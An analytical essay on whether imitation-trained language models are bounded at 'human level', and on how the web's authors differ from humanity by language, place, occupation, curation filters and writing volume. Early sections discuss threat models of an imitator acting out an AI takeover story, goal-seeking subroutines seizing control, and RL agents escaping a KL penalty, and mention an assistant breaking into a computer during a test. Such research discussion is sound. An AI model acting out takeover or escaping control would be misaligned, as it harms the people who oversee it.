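# How the Authors of Web Text Differ from Humanity, and What "Human-Level" Then Means

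## The claim that an imitator is bounded by humans

Developers first train a large language model to predict text. They gather an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web, and adjust the model until it gives high probability to the word that came next in each passage. During this stage, called pretraining, they don't reward the model for correct answers or completed tasks. A system that learns from examples of human behavior, with no reward for results, is an imitation learner, or imitator. The people whose behavior it learns to reproduce are its demonstrators.

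Some researchers think an imitator will not exceed human skill or depart from human conduct. If this human-level bound holds, advanced AI systems that learn by imitation are fairly safe because of how they learn, and regulators could be less strict with them than with other systems. These conclusions depend largely on what "human" means, and the people who write the web's text are an unusual sample of humanity.

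### Cohen and Hutter's argument

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind make the case most directly. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, a paper in the November 2025 *AI Magazine*, answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would threaten human survival. Before they get to those, Cohen and Hutter give a short argument of their own in the preprint. It has three premises:

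1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did gain it would accept human extinction.
3. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, which makes it hard to tell from one.

They use "total control" to mean control that leaves everyone else defenseless. An advanced imitator is very unlikely to take such control and then let humanity die out, because a system that did so would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human", and anyone could tell the difference.

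Cohen and Hutter use this mainly to put the burden of proof on people who predict catastrophe. Training pushes an imitator toward behavior that nobody can distinguish from a human's, so those people have to defend every step of their story. Most of the six stories involve a goal-seeking subroutine inside the imitator that takes control of its output. Unlike imitators, reinforcement learning agents learn to get as much reward as possible, and Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict the advanced long-term planners among them.

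Cohen and Hutter never specify which human they mean. "No human has ever" covers everyone who has lived, while "very few humans" is a proportion, which requires a population. Elsewhere they write of an algorithm "directed to the task of imitating a human", as if one person had produced the training data. A model that learns from the web has a vast number of demonstrators, who are not a random sample of the world's population. Whether each premise needs a representative human is a separate question, which can't be answered clearly until the candidates for that human are set out.

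### Skill and conduct

The two halves of the bound are easy to run together, and they can fail separately.

Chess illustrates the part of the claim that concerns skill. One would expect a program that learns only from weak players' games to play like a weak player. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this. Suppose several experts supply the answers in the training data, each equally often and on the same range of questions. A perfect imitator then reproduces the average of their answer probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their expected scores, which can't exceed the best expert's. If one player finds the right move 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, the imitator finds it 50 percent of the time.

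The theorem is narrow, and Zhang and colleagues, who proved it, also found a way around it by lowering the sampling temperature. This setting controls how strongly a model favors its most probable output; near zero, the model almost always gives that output. Always playing the most probable move amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators, which cancels blunders that only a few of them make. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on games between players rated no higher than 1000, and at a temperature near zero it played at a rating of around 1500. So the skill half of the claim can fail even for a simple pure imitator, if it means that an imitator can't be more skilled than its best demonstrator.

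The conduct half of the claim implies that a faithful imitator would misbehave about as often as humans do. If a firm gave the password to its bank account to an imitator that had learned from the working days of thousands of bookkeepers, the imitator would pay the invoices. It would seldom wire the balance to an account abroad, because bookkeepers seldom do that. But a few bookkeepers do embezzle, and the imitator would embezzle at about the same rate. That is reassuring when the rate is tiny and the damage limited, and less so otherwise.

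The chess model outplayed the players it imitated but still did nothing except play chess, so the claim about skill can fail while the claim about conduct holds. Some people who hope predictors will be safe don't accept the claim about skill either. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) want to get "human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities" from predictors, for instance by having a model predict what a researcher will have produced after a year's work.

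Cohen and Hutter's case depends mostly on the conduct half of the claim, but one of their replies also depends on the skill half. One of the six opposing arguments they answer is that an imitator might continue a story about an AI that takes over the world, and so act the story out. They reply that the imitator would write what a human author would write next, and that no human author can produce a takeover plan that works outside the story. An imitator that planned much better than the people it imitates, in the way the chess model outplayed its teachers, would weaken this reply.

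### How many authors become one model

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers train a language model to mimic a group of people who differ in ability and bias, rather than one person. The model must still produce a single probability for each possible next word, so it has to combine what the different members would write.

The usual way to picture this is as an author mixture. Imagine that somebody picks an author, with each author's chance equal to the fraction of the training text that he or she wrote, and that the chosen author then writes a passage. The probability of any given passage is

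P(text) = Σᵢ q(i) Pᵢ(text)

where the sum runs over all authors i. Here q(i) is author i's text share, and Pᵢ(text) is the probability that author i would write that passage. Text share has nothing to do with a person's share of the population. Somebody who writes a thousand times as much as her neighbor counts a thousand times as much in the sum, and somebody who writes nothing counts for zero. (How far text shares actually stray from population shares is a matter for measurement.)

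A predictor also has to continue text that somebody else has begun. The words so far, including whatever a user has typed, are the context, and the context is evidence about who is writing. Bayes' rule gives the update:

q(i given context) ∝ q(i) Pᵢ(context)

Each author's new weight is their text share multiplied by how likely they were to write the context, rescaled so that the weights add up to one. The prediction for the next word is the average of the authors' predictions, using these weights instead of the text shares.

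In an invented example, laypeople wrote 90 percent of a corpus's text about medicines and pharmacists wrote 10 percent. With no other information, the two groups' weights are 90 and 10. A user then types a question with a drug's generic name and a dose in milligrams per kilogram, which a pharmacist is nine times as likely as a layperson to do. The weights become 90 × 1 = 90 for laypeople and 10 × 9 = 90 for pharmacists, so the model's prediction of the next word is an even blend of what each group would write. A second, independent clue of the same strength would make the weights 90 and 810, giving pharmacists nine-tenths of the total.

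So a context that the smaller group is much more likely to write can outweigh a lopsided corpus, and fairly quickly. If both groups were equally likely to write the question, the weights would stay at 90 and 10, and at a temperature near zero the model would give the laypeople's answer almost every time. No context can give weight to a person who wrote none of the text, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. The model can at most offer what other people wrote about that person.

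In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) used a toy world to test whether neural networks behave anything like this ideal predictor. He imagined an encyclopedia whose authors are split equally among people who believe one set of propositions, people who believe a different set, and people who believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them without information about who wrote each article.

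The articles the network generated fell into the three camps in nearly the original proportions: 31 percent fit the first camp, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the believers in everything. The articles contradicted one another, but each tended to stick with one kind of author. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's camp from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set that state at the start to the average for first-camp articles, the network produced first-camp propositions 89 percent of the time. From the text alone, the network had learned each camp's share of the text and something very like the updating rule.

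This was a tiny world with three types of author, and Andreas grants that real language models do not infer their authors so cleanly. Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that a large model simulates just one author at a time, because what people write depends on their surroundings, so the model must also capture a good deal of the world around them. That seems right, but the formula still works if i stands for an author in a situation ("a pharmacist who is answering a colleague in a hurry") rather than for a person. Some of the authors aren't people, since programs write part of the web.

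### Four candidates for "the human"

With the mixture in hand, the vague word splits into at least four things that somebody might mean by it:

1. A person drawn at random from humanity, with the same chance for everyone alive.
2. The author of a word drawn at random from the corpus. Each author's chance is his or her text share, q(i).
3. The best author on the task at hand.
4. The kind of author that the context selects, with chances given by q(i given context).

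Suppose someone asks in English whether two particular medicines are safe to take together. A person drawn at random from humanity probably can't read the question. Whoever wrote a random word in the corpus probably can, and writes a lot, but is most likely not a pharmacist. The best author may be a clinical pharmacologist who has published on that interaction. The author that the context selects depends on the question's wording. A chatty message draws the kind of reply that such messages get on forums, while a formal note in the style of a hospital referral draws something closer to a hospital's answer. "Human-level" advice could mean any of these, and the best would be far better than the worst.

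If the formula is roughly right, a pure imitator reproduces the author that the context selects. When the context carries no information about who is writing, it reproduces whoever wrote a word picked at random from the corpus. A person drawn at random from humanity plays no part in the training, and is a relevant comparison only if somebody has shown that the corpus resembles humanity or that the difference doesn't matter for the purpose.

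The best author, against whom Zhang and colleagues measure their models, is a trickier case. A user would usually like that person's answer but can't simply ask for it. Hubinger and colleagues explain that a prompt conditions a model on a piece of text, never on a fact about the world. For example, the words "New York Times" typed above an article are weaker evidence that the Times published it than the article's appearance on the newspaper's own site. By the same logic, a prompt saying that the world's leading expert wrote the following passage selects for people who write such claims, who may be experts but may also be selling something.

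Selection can also make a model better overall than any individual author, even without a change in sampling temperature. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a lawyer and a cryptographer. Lawyers comment more than other people on questions of law, so they get more weight on those questions, and cryptographers get more weight on questions about ciphers. The model may do no better than the relevant specialist on any one question, but it does better than either of them across both fields because neither can do the other's job. The theorem about averages doesn't rule this out, since it assumes that each expert's weight is the same on every question. Zhang and colleagues left open what happens without that assumption.

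### Which systems the claim covers

The claimed bound applies to pure imitators, but the leading models of 2026 are not trained by imitation alone. After pretraining, their developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more probable. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) described all the cutting-edge language models of the time as reinforcement learning agents with a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those of a "base policy" that only predicts.

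A record score from such a model therefore doesn't refute the skill half of the claim, because the model may have used trial and reward to find methods that no demonstrator ever used. Similarly, an assistant's conduct isn't evidence for or against Cohen and Hutter, whether it breaks into a computer during a test or behaves politely. Fair tests need models that have only been pretrained, or small models that researchers build for the purpose, like the chess-playing models.

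Cohen and colleagues argue that penalizing a reinforcement learner for departing from an imitator doesn't ensure that it stays as safe as the imitator, at least for advanced agents. They prove that when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted agent would do, the penalty does not reliably control a strong reinforcement learner. They also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found signs that the result plausibly matters in practice, though they judged the systems of 2025 too weak to show the failure in its exact form. Cohen and Hutter, two of the paper's four authors, themselves support the argument that imitators are safe.

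The author mixture may still matter a great deal for these other models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, an assistant's character comes partly from what the web's authors wrote, even though the human-level bound no longer applies to the assistant.

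## Who writes the text that models learn from

A group's overweight ratio is its text share divided by its population share, which is its fraction of living people. In a corpus that represented humanity, every group's ratio would be 1. A group with a ratio of 2 has twice the text it would have if everyone wrote the same amount, and a group with a ratio of 0.5 has half.

Most web pages have no reliable record of who wrote them, so researchers can't work out these ratios author by author. They estimate them from clues that a program can read on a page, such as its language, the country code in its address, or the site owner's self-description.

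Many of the figures come from Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly copies a large part of the web and publishes the copies. Developers take much of their training text from these copies. Hugging Face (2026) put Common Crawl's April 2026 crawl at about 2.19 billion pages. Skrenta (2026) writes in *Q2 2026 Update*, a message to the foundation's mailing list, that the dataset should be "representative of the open web". That is a sensible aim for a web archive, but even a perfect copy of the web would leave out everyone who publishes nothing on it.

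### Language

Language is the easiest clue to measure about who writes web text. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl's pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column here is the first share divided by the second.

| Language | Share of pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) | Overweight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
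| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

English has by far the most pages, but Japanese and German have more pages per speaker. This is partly because the 18.5 percent includes everyone who learned English as a second language, and many of them probably never publish in it. Native speakers are a much smaller group, so if they wrote most of the English pages, their own overweight ratio would be far above 2.3.

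The skew is worst outside the largest languages. Gujarati, spoken mainly in western India, has about 65.5 million native speakers but only 0.0127 percent of the pages in a recent Common Crawl release, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* (2026). Those speakers are about 0.8 percent of humanity, so the overweight ratio is 0.0127 ÷ 0.8, or roughly 0.016. English has about 140 times as many pages per speaker as Gujarati.

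A program generated the Keenable report and nobody reviewed it, so its numbers need checking. The page share comes from Common Crawl's official statistics and would amount to about 280,000 pages in a crawl of 2.19 billion. Sketch Engine's *guTenTen*, a collection of Gujarati web text from 2021, has 296,248 pages, which is the same order of magnitude. Those pages contain about 88.6 million words, or about 1.33 words per native Gujarati speaker.

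Keenable also estimates that about 1.7 billion people, a fifth of humanity, are native speakers of languages that each have less than 0.1 percent of the pages. The report traced speaker counts to sources for only seven of the 122 language codes, and it calls the total preliminary. The general picture is still believable, since Hindi, the third most spoken language in the world, has about 0.2 percent of Common Crawl, according to *Chitrakshara* (2026), which puts all Indian languages together at around 1 percent.

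Measurement error explains some of this gap. Common Crawl runs a language detector over each HTML page and counts only the first language the detector returns, according to Hugging Face's copy of the statistics. A page that is half English and half Gujarati can therefore drop out of the Gujarati count. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test for language models, warns that the crawl probably undercounts languages with non-Latin scripts relative to their real presence online. The shares also count pages, which vary in length, while models learn from words. Such errors could plausibly shift Gujarati's ratio by a factor of two or three, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of 140.

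Developers can raise or lower a language's share when they build a training set, though they start from the text that exists. *Goldfish* (2024) reports that the training text for XGLM, an earlier multilingual model, included 71 gigabytes of Norwegian, which has 5.4 million native speakers, and 0.01 gigabytes of Quechua, which has 7.3 million. That is about 13,000 bytes per native speaker of Norwegian and between one and two bytes per native speaker of Quechua.

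When few people write in a language online, a single institution can supply a noticeable part of the text in that language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched articles from state media against FineWeb2, a large open corpus of text in languages other than English. In several languages with little web text, the outlets of one or a few states supply between 5 and 18 percent of the pages. State media account for 5.3 percent of the Arabic pages and 3.4 percent of the Turkish ones, mostly from outlets that the government controls. Russian and Chinese state media also publish a great deal, but they account for only 1.0 and 0.2 percent of the pages in those languages because there is so much other text.

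### Why estimates of English disagree

Published figures for the English share of the web range from a fifth to more than half. W3Techs, a company that surveys web technology, reports in *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) that 49.5 percent of websites were in English on 15 August 2026, 1.3 percent in Chinese and 0.1 percent in Bengali. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates in *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) that 20.08 percent of web pages are in English, 19.04 percent in Chinese and 3.77 percent in Hindi.

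W3Techs appears to give each website one language, while OBDILCI tries to count every language version of a site. A web of three sites, for example, might have a blog in English, a shop in Japanese, and an airline site in English and six other languages. If the airline site counts only as English, two of the three sites, or 67 percent, are English. If every language version counts, two of the nine versions, or 22 percent, are English.

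This matters a lot in practice, because a third of the million most visited sites are multilingual, with an average of seven languages each. Across all the sites, that is about three language versions per site, as in the invented example.

The choice of sites also affects the estimates. W3Techs looks at the million most visited, and OBDILCI's *English@Web* objects that these are under half a percent of all websites and lean towards the biggest languages. OBDILCI's own figures suggest that this matters little for English, which OBDILCI estimates at 21.77 percent of pages on the top million sites and 20.08 percent on the whole web. The disagreement about English is mostly over how to count a multilingual site. The choice of sites explains most of the disagreement about Chinese, whose estimated share falls from 19.04 percent on the whole web to 2.77 percent on the top million sites.

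A change of sample may also explain why English falls from 63.6 percent in January 2022 to 49.3 percent in January 2025 in W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). A real shift that large in three years is implausible. During 2022, W3Techs switched from a list of ten million popular sites, which another company had stopped publishing, to its present list of one million.

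OBDILCI is a party to this dispute and calls the higher figures "misinformation". Much of its own estimate for the whole web comes from a model, because nobody can crawl everything. In the model's results, a language's share of content stays close to its share of internet users. Ten languages, including Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, together account for 35.81 percent of users and 34.45 percent of content. OBDILCI interprets this as an economic regularity in which supply follows demand. But if the model is partly built on that regularity, the close match is not evidence for it.

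Common Crawl's figure for English, 42.1 percent, doesn't fit either camp. Common Crawl counts pages, which largely avoids the problem with multilingual sites, yet its figure is twice OBDILCI's. The crawler seems to fetch a larger share of English pages than the web contains. Common Crawl acknowledges in *Expanding the Language and Cultural Coverage of Common Crawl* (Ortiz Suarez, 2024) that its data "has always been biased towards English content". The foundation has since asked speakers of other languages to submit addresses of sites to crawl.

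The crawl's figure is the right one for a trained model, since a model can't learn from pages that the crawler never fetched. With OBDILCI's page share, however, the overweight ratio of English would be 20.08 ÷ 18.5, or about 1.1. If OBDILCI is right, English speakers are barely over-represented on the web, and most of their advantage in the training text comes from how the crawler finds pages, which a developer could fix.

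### Place

A page in English may come from Texas, Lagos or Rotterdam, so its language doesn't show where its author lives. Some web addresses end in a country code, which gives some indication. Common Crawl (2026) groups these endings by continent, and for 2026 it assigns 29.70 percent of pages to Europe, 8.89 percent to Asia, 2.97 percent to South America and 0.61 percent to Africa. Another 44.95 percent end in .com or .net and could come from anywhere.

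Among the pages that have a continent, Africa's share is about 1.3 percent. Nearly a fifth of humanity lives there, so Africa's share of these pages is about 0.07 times its share of the world's people. Africa was even less represented in 2009, when it had 0.03 percent of all pages. But the same table gives North America only 1.59 percent, which is far too low as an estimate of how much Americans write. American sites mostly use endings such as .com and .org, which the table does not assign to a continent. Africa's share also omits African companies with .com addresses, and nobody knows how common those are.

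### Occupations, organizations and countries

The most detailed evidence about who runs websites comes from what their owners write about themselves. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) searched 24 Common Crawl releases from 2020 to 2023 and found 10.3 million English-language sites with a page called "about", "about us", "about me" or "bio". From each site, it took the self-description and, as a sample of the site's text, one other page chosen at random.

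The researchers then separated individuals from organizations. A web address that contains "about-us" points to an organization, and one with "about-me" or "bio" points to an individual. Many sites use only "about", so for those they trained a classifier on features such as how often "I" and "we" appear and how many people the page names. In testing, it scored 89.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. They classified 7.7 million sites as belonging to organizations and 2.6 million as belonging to individuals.

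Three-quarters of the sites, then, have no single person behind them. People probably wrote the text as part of a job, and a plumber would describe the firm's reliability differently on its website than to a friend. The author mixture can account for this if an "author" is a person in a particular situation. But having so much text from people speaking for their employers is still a small problem for anyone who hopes a model will behave like a typical human.

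To find occupations, Lucy and colleagues labeled 1,000 sentences by hand, marking phrases in which a writer claims a role ("I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother"), and fine-tuned a language model to find more of them. It found at least one role on 77.7 percent of individuals' pages, or about 2 million sites, with an average of 5.5 roles on each. The researchers then grouped the roles using an American classification of occupations. The commonest families were:

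- arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, on 1.1 million sites
- production, on 620,000
- community and social service, on 452,000
- computing and mathematics, on 365,000
- teaching and libraries, on 308,000.

A site can appear in more than one family. A designer's site counts under both the arts and production, so the production entry does not mean that many factory workers write blogs.

More than half of the individuals who stated a role put themselves in the arts and media family, which surely employs far less than half of the world's workers. Even if it employed one worker in twenty, which seems generous, it would be overrepresented among these sites by a factor of about 11. Farming employs roughly a quarter of the world's workers but isn't among the five most common families. Unlike a farmer who sells maize at the local market, photographers and writers need websites to find customers.

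For places, Lucy and colleagues ran a program that finds place names in a text and works out which country each one is in. They labeled each site with the country that its "about" page mentioned most, and could do this for 63.2 percent of sites. When they checked 200 pages by hand, about 79 percent of the sites with a country really did come from the one mentioned most. (A firm may have its founder in one country and its customers in another.)

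Most of the sites came from the United States and the United Kingdom. The rest of the ten most common countries were India, Canada, Australia, China, Germany, New Zealand, Italy and South Africa. New Zealand had more of these sites than South Africa, even though it has about five million people, South Africa has more than sixty million, and English is widely used in public life in both. So even among countries where people write in English, population is a poor guide to the number of sites.

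These numbers have three large gaps as a description of a whole training corpus. They cover only pages that a detector classified as probably English. They also cover only sites with exactly one clear "about" page, which excludes people who write on somebody else's site, such as contributors to forums and Wikipedia. Finally, they count each site once, so a photographer with four pages counts as much as a newspaper with four million, whereas in a model's training text a small number of prolific sources count for far more than the rest.

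### Age, sex and education

Lucy and colleagues didn't try to measure race or gender, because people state them less often on an "about" page and the researchers thought guessing would produce too many errors. Evidence on age, sex and schooling usually comes from surveys of particular sites. Surveys of Wikipedia editors and Stack Overflow programmers have for years found that most respondents are men.

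Such surveys count each respondent equally, but a model learns from every word, so people who write more have more influence on it. Suppose women were 20 percent of a site's contributors. If each wrote half as much as the average man, women would have written 11 percent of the text. If each wrote twice as much, they would have written 33 percent. Without data on how much each person writes, a survey can't distinguish these cases. Surveys also miss contributors who never answer them.

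Many people have written none of the text that models learn from, and no survey is needed to show this. About a quarter of living people are under fifteen, and small children write nothing. Several hundred million adults cannot read, and many other people have no internet connection. OBDILCI estimated that about 63 percent of the world's speakers were connected in 2024, but it counts bilingual people once for each language, so the figure is not a share of individual people. Anyone who has written none of the text has a zero share of it, and no prompt can raise that share.

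People who don't write online still appear in other people's writing. A grandson posts his grandmother's recipes, and an aid worker describes a village meeting. The model then learns about the grandmother from her grandson's account, which may be loving and detailed but reflects his view of her.

### How curation changes the mixture

Developers don't train on a raw crawl. They remove duplicates, junk and pages in the wrong language, and they may repeat text that they think is especially good. Each step changes the text shares. If r(i) is the average number of times that a word by author i appears in the final training set, the new share is

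q′(i) = q(i) r(i) / Σⱼ q(j) r(j)

where the sum runs over all authors j. An author whose pages the filter removes has r = 0. If half of the author's text survives, r is 0.5, and if all of it survives and the developer uses it three times, r is 3. A group gains when its r is above the average for the corpus and loses when it is below.

*FineWeb2* (2025) openly documents a current pipeline for building training data. The pipeline takes almost 100 Common Crawl releases, identifies the language of each document, removes duplicates and filters out poor text. It then repeats some of the remaining documents, depending on their quality and how many copies the crawl contained. The resulting dataset has 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages. Models performed better after each successive step, which gives developers a practical reason to process text this way. Because the last step gives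 text more weight partly for having been copied, the dataset reflects readers' choices as well as authors'.

*AboutMe* mainly examines how filters affect particular groups. Lucy and colleagues took ten filters from the published recipes of earlier language models, ran each one on the sampled pages, and compared whose text they removed.

One of the ten was a set of rules that Google DeepMind wrote for a model called Gopher. A page passes if, among other things, it has between 50 and 100,000 words, doesn't repeat itself too much, and contains at least two of eight common English words such as "the" and "of". These neutral-looking rules removed 47 percent of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19 percent from sites about law, as well as 42 percent of jewelry designers' pages and 16 percent of counselors'. Jewelers' pages show pictures with short captions, so they are more likely to fail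 the rules than counselors' pages, which are written in paragraphs.

The differences between regions were smaller. The Gopher rules removed 31 percent of pages from eastern Asia and 26 percent from northern Europe, leaving 69 and 74 percent. This raises northern Europe's weight relative to eastern Asia's by a factor of only 1.07, far less than the factor of 140 between English and Gujarati.

Quality classifiers can have a larger effect on whose pages remain. To build one, a developer picks text that seems good, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users have linked to, and trains a simple program to distinguish it from random web pages. The program then scores every page by how much it resembles the good text. Lucy and colleagues tested a strict filter that kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages. When the good text came from Reddit links, the filter kept 32 percent of pages from news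 and media sites, raising their share of all pages from 1.4 percent to 4.5 percent. It kept 43 percent of game developers' pages. When the researchers instead removed only the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, the filter removed 31 percent of home inspectors' pages.

"Quality" in this sense depends partly on subject. A classifier trained on Wikipedia gave high scores to pages by sopranos, conductors and composers and low ones to pages by wedding planners and, again, home inspectors. Home inspectors don't write much that resembles an encyclopedia, and nobody seems to have meant to exclude them. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower on all five scoring-based quality filters, though the relationship was small.

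Lucy and colleagues recount that Suchin Gururangan and others had tested for differences by wealth and schooling more directly in 2022. They ran a copy of the quality filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to accept articles from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. The writers were all teenagers doing roughly the same job, so subject matter is a less plausible explanation than it is for game developers and home inspectors. But *AboutMe* found no significant relationship between a country's wealth and its filter scores, so the pattern within American schools doesn't simply extend to differences between countries.

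Language detectors reintroduce some of the geographic bias. Even in this sample of mostly English pages, one common detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from eastern Asia as one from northern Europe. This was partly because many eastern Asian sites sell equipment, and product lists get low scores everywhere. But after the researchers controlled for topic and length, Asian pages still scored lower than any other continent's on all four detectors. The detectors handled names of people, products and places poorly, as well as pages that mix English with another language. If someone in Taipei publishes good English next to a Chinese translation, the whole page may be removed.

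Individuals' pages did better than organizations' on every filter. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organizations', which tend to be shorter and more repetitive. The researchers had expected organizations to do better because they have editors and money. The effect is too small to change the finding that organizations run most of the sites.

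Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but developers combine them, and prominent commercial models often aren't documented well enough for anyone to repeat the tests. The size of the combined effect in a leading model is therefore unknown. Judging by the filters in the study, curation changes the balance among subjects and occupations by small multiples, while the balance among languages is off by a factor of a hundred or more before filtering. Developers can counteract either imbalance by repeating underrepresented text, but repeating a few hundred thousand Gujarati pages can't add writing from people who never published.

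### Text written by machines

The writers discussed so far have all been people or organizations, but programs also produce web text. They have long filled in weather reports and product listings, and since late 2022 anyone has been able to ask a chatbot for an essay and post it. The *AboutMe* sample stops in June 2023, so it mostly predates the large increase in chatbot-written text.

The share of text written by machines is hard to measure because detectors, which classify text by its style, make mistakes. Suppose machines wrote 10 percent of a set of pages, and a detector catches 80 percent of those but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the human ones. It would report 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 percent. If machines had written none of the pages, it would still report 5 percent. Many people also have a model polish their drafts, or polish a model's draft themselves, and the resulting text is not clearly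 human or machine-written. Any percentage given for "AI-written" text should come with the detector's error rates and a definition of the term.

Translation also makes the language figures less reliable. OBDILCI attributes part of the web's growing variety of languages to improving translation programs. When a company in Ohio uses a program to translate its help pages into Turkish, the number of Turkish pages rises even though no Turkish speaker wrote them. Authorship may therefore be even more skewed toward speakers of larger languages than each language's share of web text suggests.

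Machine text can shift the mixture of authors in a corpus, because people mostly use models at settings that favor the most likely answer, and they publish the output they like. If a model had learned the human mixture perfectly and people published samples of its output without selecting among them, adding any amount of that text would leave each kind of author's share unchanged. But suppose 80 percent of human writers give one answer to some question and 20 percent give another. A model at a temperature near zero gives the majority's answer every time. If such output makes up a quarter of the next corpus, the majority's share becomes 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 100 = 85 percent, and the minority's drops from 20 percent to 15, even though nobody filtered it out.

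Reinforcement learning makes it even less accurate to call web text "human". Most of the chatbots whose text fills the web were trained with it, so some of what they write reflects what earned a reward rather than what a person would have written. A new model trained only to imitate this text is still a pure imitator, since it has received no reward of its own, but some of what it imitates was written by chatbots. Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on a good imitation of humans being hard to tell from a human, which doesn't hold for the machine-written part of the corpus, where a good imitation is hard to tell from a chatbot. A developer who wanted the argument to apply cleanly could train only on text from before late 2022, but the model would have no information about the years since.

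## How the most active writers outweigh everyone else

If a teacher asks each pupil in a class how many children are in their family, the average answer will be higher than the average for local families. A family with five children has five chances of having a child in the class, a family with one child has one chance, and a couple without children has none. Statisticians call this size-biased sampling. Training text has the same bias, because a person's chance of having written a randomly chosen word is proportional to how much that person has written.

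Web text is skewed between groups, such as English and Gujarati speakers or photographers and farmers. Size bias also skews it within each group, so a corpus with exactly the right number of words from every country and occupation could still give a poor picture of the people in them.

### When activity distorts a trait

Let w be the amount a person writes, and let B be 1 if the person has some trait and 0 otherwise. E[ ] is the average over all people, including those who write nothing, so E[B] is the fraction of people with the trait.

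To get the trait's average over text, weight each person by w. Add up w × B for everybody and divide by the total amount of text. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by the number of people turns it into E[wB]/E[w]. The covariance of w and B is E[wB] − E[w]E[B] by definition, so E[wB] equals E[w]E[B] + Cov(w,B). Dividing by E[w] gives

E[wB] / E[w] = E[B] + Cov(w,B) / E[w]

The last term accounts for all of the distortion. It is positive if people with the trait write more than average, negative if they write less, and zero if the trait and the amount of writing are uncorrelated. For example, if left-handed people write as much on average as right-handed people, left-handers' share of the text equals their share of the population, even if a handful of people write nearly everything.

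Suppose that 10 percent of people write 80 percent of the text. A fifth of these heavy writers enjoy insulting strangers, and so do 5 percent of everybody else. The trait's share of people is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 percent. Its share of the text is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 percent, so people who enjoy insulting strangers have an overweight ratio of about 2.6. (That doesn't make 17 percent of the text insulting. Most of what these people write may be about gardening.)

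The trait can also be underrepresented in the text. If 2 percent of the heavy writers and 7 percent of everybody else had the trait, 6.5 percent of people would still have it, but they would have written only 3 percent of the text.

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the distortion can also be written as

correlation of w and B × (standard deviation of w ÷ average of w) × standard deviation of B

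In the first example these three numbers are about 0.18, 2.3 and 0.25, and their product is the 10.5-point gap between 6.5 and 17 percent. The correlation of 0.18, which most people would call weak, matters here because people write such unequal amounts, as measured by the 2.3.

### How unequally people write

Several research groups have counted posts per person. Pew Research Center (2019) asked the Twitter users on a survey panel representative of American adults for permission to look at their accounts, then counted their tweets. The median user posted two a month. Pew's later count covered three months in the summer of 2021.

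*Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (Machado, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) uses an archive of every public comment on Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums. Reddit had about 10 million commenters a month in 2021, spread over some 200,000 forums. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) studies 260 million comments by 6.2 million users of Naver News, South Korea's largest news site, from 2008 to 2020.

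| Platform | Who counts as a user | Most active users | Their share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2019 study (Pew Research Center) | American adults with an account | Top 10% | 80% |
| Twitter, summer 2021 (Pew Research Center) | American adults with an account | Top 25% | 97% |
| Reddit, one month in 2021 (Machado and colleagues) | Anyone who commented that month | Top 20% | 84% |
| Naver News, 2008–2020 (Kim and Noh) | Anyone who commented | Top 10% | 50% |

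Naver looks much more equal than Twitter partly because the studies counted different groups of people, as the second column shows. Pew included people who had an account but hardly used it. In the 2021 study, the typical user outside the top quarter posted nothing in a month. The Reddit and Naver studies leave out everyone who only reads, which makes the remaining users look more alike. An old rule of thumb says that 90 percent of a site's users never post, though Kim and Noh note that nobody has tested it rigorously. If it held for Reddit in a given month, the 20 percent of commenters who write 84 percent of the comments would be only 2 percent of the site's users.

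Large forums are more unequal than small ones. Machado and colleagues found that a forum with U commenters gets roughly U + 0.33 × U^1.27 comments in a month. That is about 3 comments per person in a forum with 1,000 commenters, and about 8 per person in one with 100,000. Most of the extra activity comes from a core of users who make up a smaller share of the larger forum. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers simulated forums by drawing users at random, which suggests that people behave differently in large forums, and not just that large forums are more likely to include a few rare, very active people.

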